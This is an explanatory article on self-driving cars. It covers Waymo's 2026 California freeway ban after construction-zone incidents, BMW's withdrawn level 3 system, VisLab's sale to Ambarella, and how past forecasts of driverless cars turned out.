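Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Sources disagree on how many places it serves. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 15 metropolitan areas. The two sources may draw the boundaries between areas differently.

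Google's team had concentrated on freeways at first because they seemed simpler than city streets, but Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025. Removing the safety driver probably explains the delay. Freeway driving is easier for a computer most of the time, but stopping in a lane or making any mistake at 65 mph can cause a serious crash. On a quiet street, a confused car can stop and wait for help with little danger.

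On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which officers use their cars to slow or hold back traffic behind them. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV called these operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said similar incidents had happened on 18 May.

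Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, its second halt of the year, but continued normal service on city streets. It had been using freeways in Miami and Austin as well as in the three areas in California and Arizona. The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

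Waymo's answer is relevant but does not settle the matter. Waymo compares well with human drivers on crash figures, but those figures leave out a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone, even though it has clearly put people in danger. Crashes into work zones are also too rare to show up quickly in an average over all kinds of road. The DMV judged the hazard from a repeated pattern of behaviour, much as a driving examiner would, so it did not have to wait for somebody to be hurt.

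Roadworks were also one of the oldest problems in the field. BMW's engineers had listed them among the limits of their 2011 car, Brin had complained about construction zones in 2012, and VisLab included them among its open problems in 2013. In those trials, a person usually drove instead. IEEE Spectrum reported that at a 2016 symposium, RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra asked what Google would do when its car met a situation it could not handle. By 2026, Waymo could deal with such situations well enough to run a large service on city streets, but not on Californian freeways.

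### BMW sells level 3, then withdraws it

BMW took more than 12 years to get from its A9 drive to a car whose owner could legally look away from the road. BMW Group (2023) announced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in November 2023, for customers in Germany. The system became available in March 2024 for €6,000, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

The product was much more limited than the 2011 prototype. It worked only on motorways and up to 60 km/h, while the prototype had driven at up to 130 km/h. BMWBLOG reports that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or at temperatures below 3 °C. The product was more limited because the prototype's driver was responsible for watching the road constantly and correcting any mistake, whereas a customer could read e-mails and needed time to take over. A car at 130 km/h also has nearly five times the kinetic energy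 of the same car at 60 km/h.

BMW dropped its level 3 option when it updated the 7 Series in 2026. At a question session after its annual conference in March, the company said demand was too low for the system to be profitable. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) points to the expensive lidar and the few situations in which drivers could use the system. Mercedes-Benz, which had offered level 3 since 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 95 km/h, also shelved its version.

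In its place, BMW sells the latest version of its Motorway Assistant, a level 2 system that it has offered since 2023. This version first appeared on the new iX3, in a package that costs €1,450. The driver can let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must watch the road, and a camera near the rear-view mirror enforces this by checking whether the driver is paying attention. The car can change lanes once the driver confirms with a glance. Customers have therefore preferred a system that costs a quarter as much and is closer to what BMW's engineers were doing on the A9 in 2011. It also relies on driver supervision, an approach Google gave up on after its employees used its cars to commute.

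BMW is extending this system to 21 countries by the end of 2026, according to Potter's *BMW Expands Hands-Off Driving To 21 Countries With New OTA Update*. *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that in 2027 the system will also help with turns, junctions and roundabouts in towns, still under the driver's supervision. In late November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still developing level 3, though it was not offering it.

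### VisLab becomes part of a chipmaker

Ambarella, which designs video-processing chips, bought VisLab in 2015, and VisLab did not go on to run a taxi service or build cars for sale. Ambarella had an obvious use for software that could find a pedestrian in a pair of camera images. In 2018 it demonstrated a self-driving car called EVA on roads in Silicon Valley, using stereo cameras and its own chips.

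This suited the laboratory's original plan better than a robotaxi would have. VisLab had wanted to supply carmakers with cheap sensing that they could hide in the bodywork, and even before the sale it was moving its stereo vision software onto small, low-power hardware. The largest driverless service, however, grew out of the approach VisLab had argued against, which used prominent sensors and detailed maps, so Templeton's criticism has held up well for a first generation of driverless cars.

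### How the forecasts turned out

The table separates a first service in a limited area from general availability, when people in most places can use the technology. It includes a forecast Urmson made in June 2019, after co-founding the self-driving company Aurora. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes the forecast from an interview in Slate.

| Forecast | First limited service | General availability |
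|---|---|---|
| Markoff, 2010: more than eight years to deployment | Correct; it took ten | Not reached |
| Brin, 2012: people can "experience" it within about five years | Partly correct; Mahan rode alone in 2015, but there was no public driverless service | Missed |
| Brin, 2012: commercially available within a decade | Correct for rides in Phoenix | Missed |
| BMW and Continental, 2013: motorway functions ready from 2020 | About four years late, and only up to 60 km/h | Missed; withdrawn in 2026 |
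| Urmson, 2015: no need for the son's licence by about the end of 2019 | Missed by about a year | Missed |
| Urmson, 2016: three to 30 years, depending on the place | Correct | Open until 2046 |
| Shladover, 2016: restricted level 4 within a decade, level 5 around 2075 | Correct on the date | Open |
| BMW, 2016: levels 3 to 5 in series production by 2021 | Level 3 about three years late; no level 4 or 5 | Missed |
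| Urmson, 2019: a handful of cities in five to ten years, everywhere in 30 to 50 | Correct | Open |

Some of the forecasts that came true were easy to get right. "More than eight years" set only a minimum, and a range of three to 30 years was very unlikely to be wrong. Urmson's 2019 forecast was riskier because it gave a number of places and a date. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars were running in four cities.

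Shladover's forecast was also partly wrong. The first large level 4 service was a taxi fleet on busy city streets, where it made the left turns across traffic that the essay had given as an example of what was hard for computers. Shladover expected the most common form to be private cars that need no supervision on motorways, but these are still not on sale. The doubts about level 3 proved sound, however, since BMW's version never got beyond slow traffic.

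The least accurate promises left out the conditions the cars needed. BMW's engineers knew in 2011 that their car needed a mapped motorway without roadworks, and Urmson knew in 2015 that Google's cars had trouble with rain. If the companies had stated these limits along with their dates, people could have seen that a self-driving taxi in sunny Phoenix was realistic long before a car that made a driving licence unnecessary.
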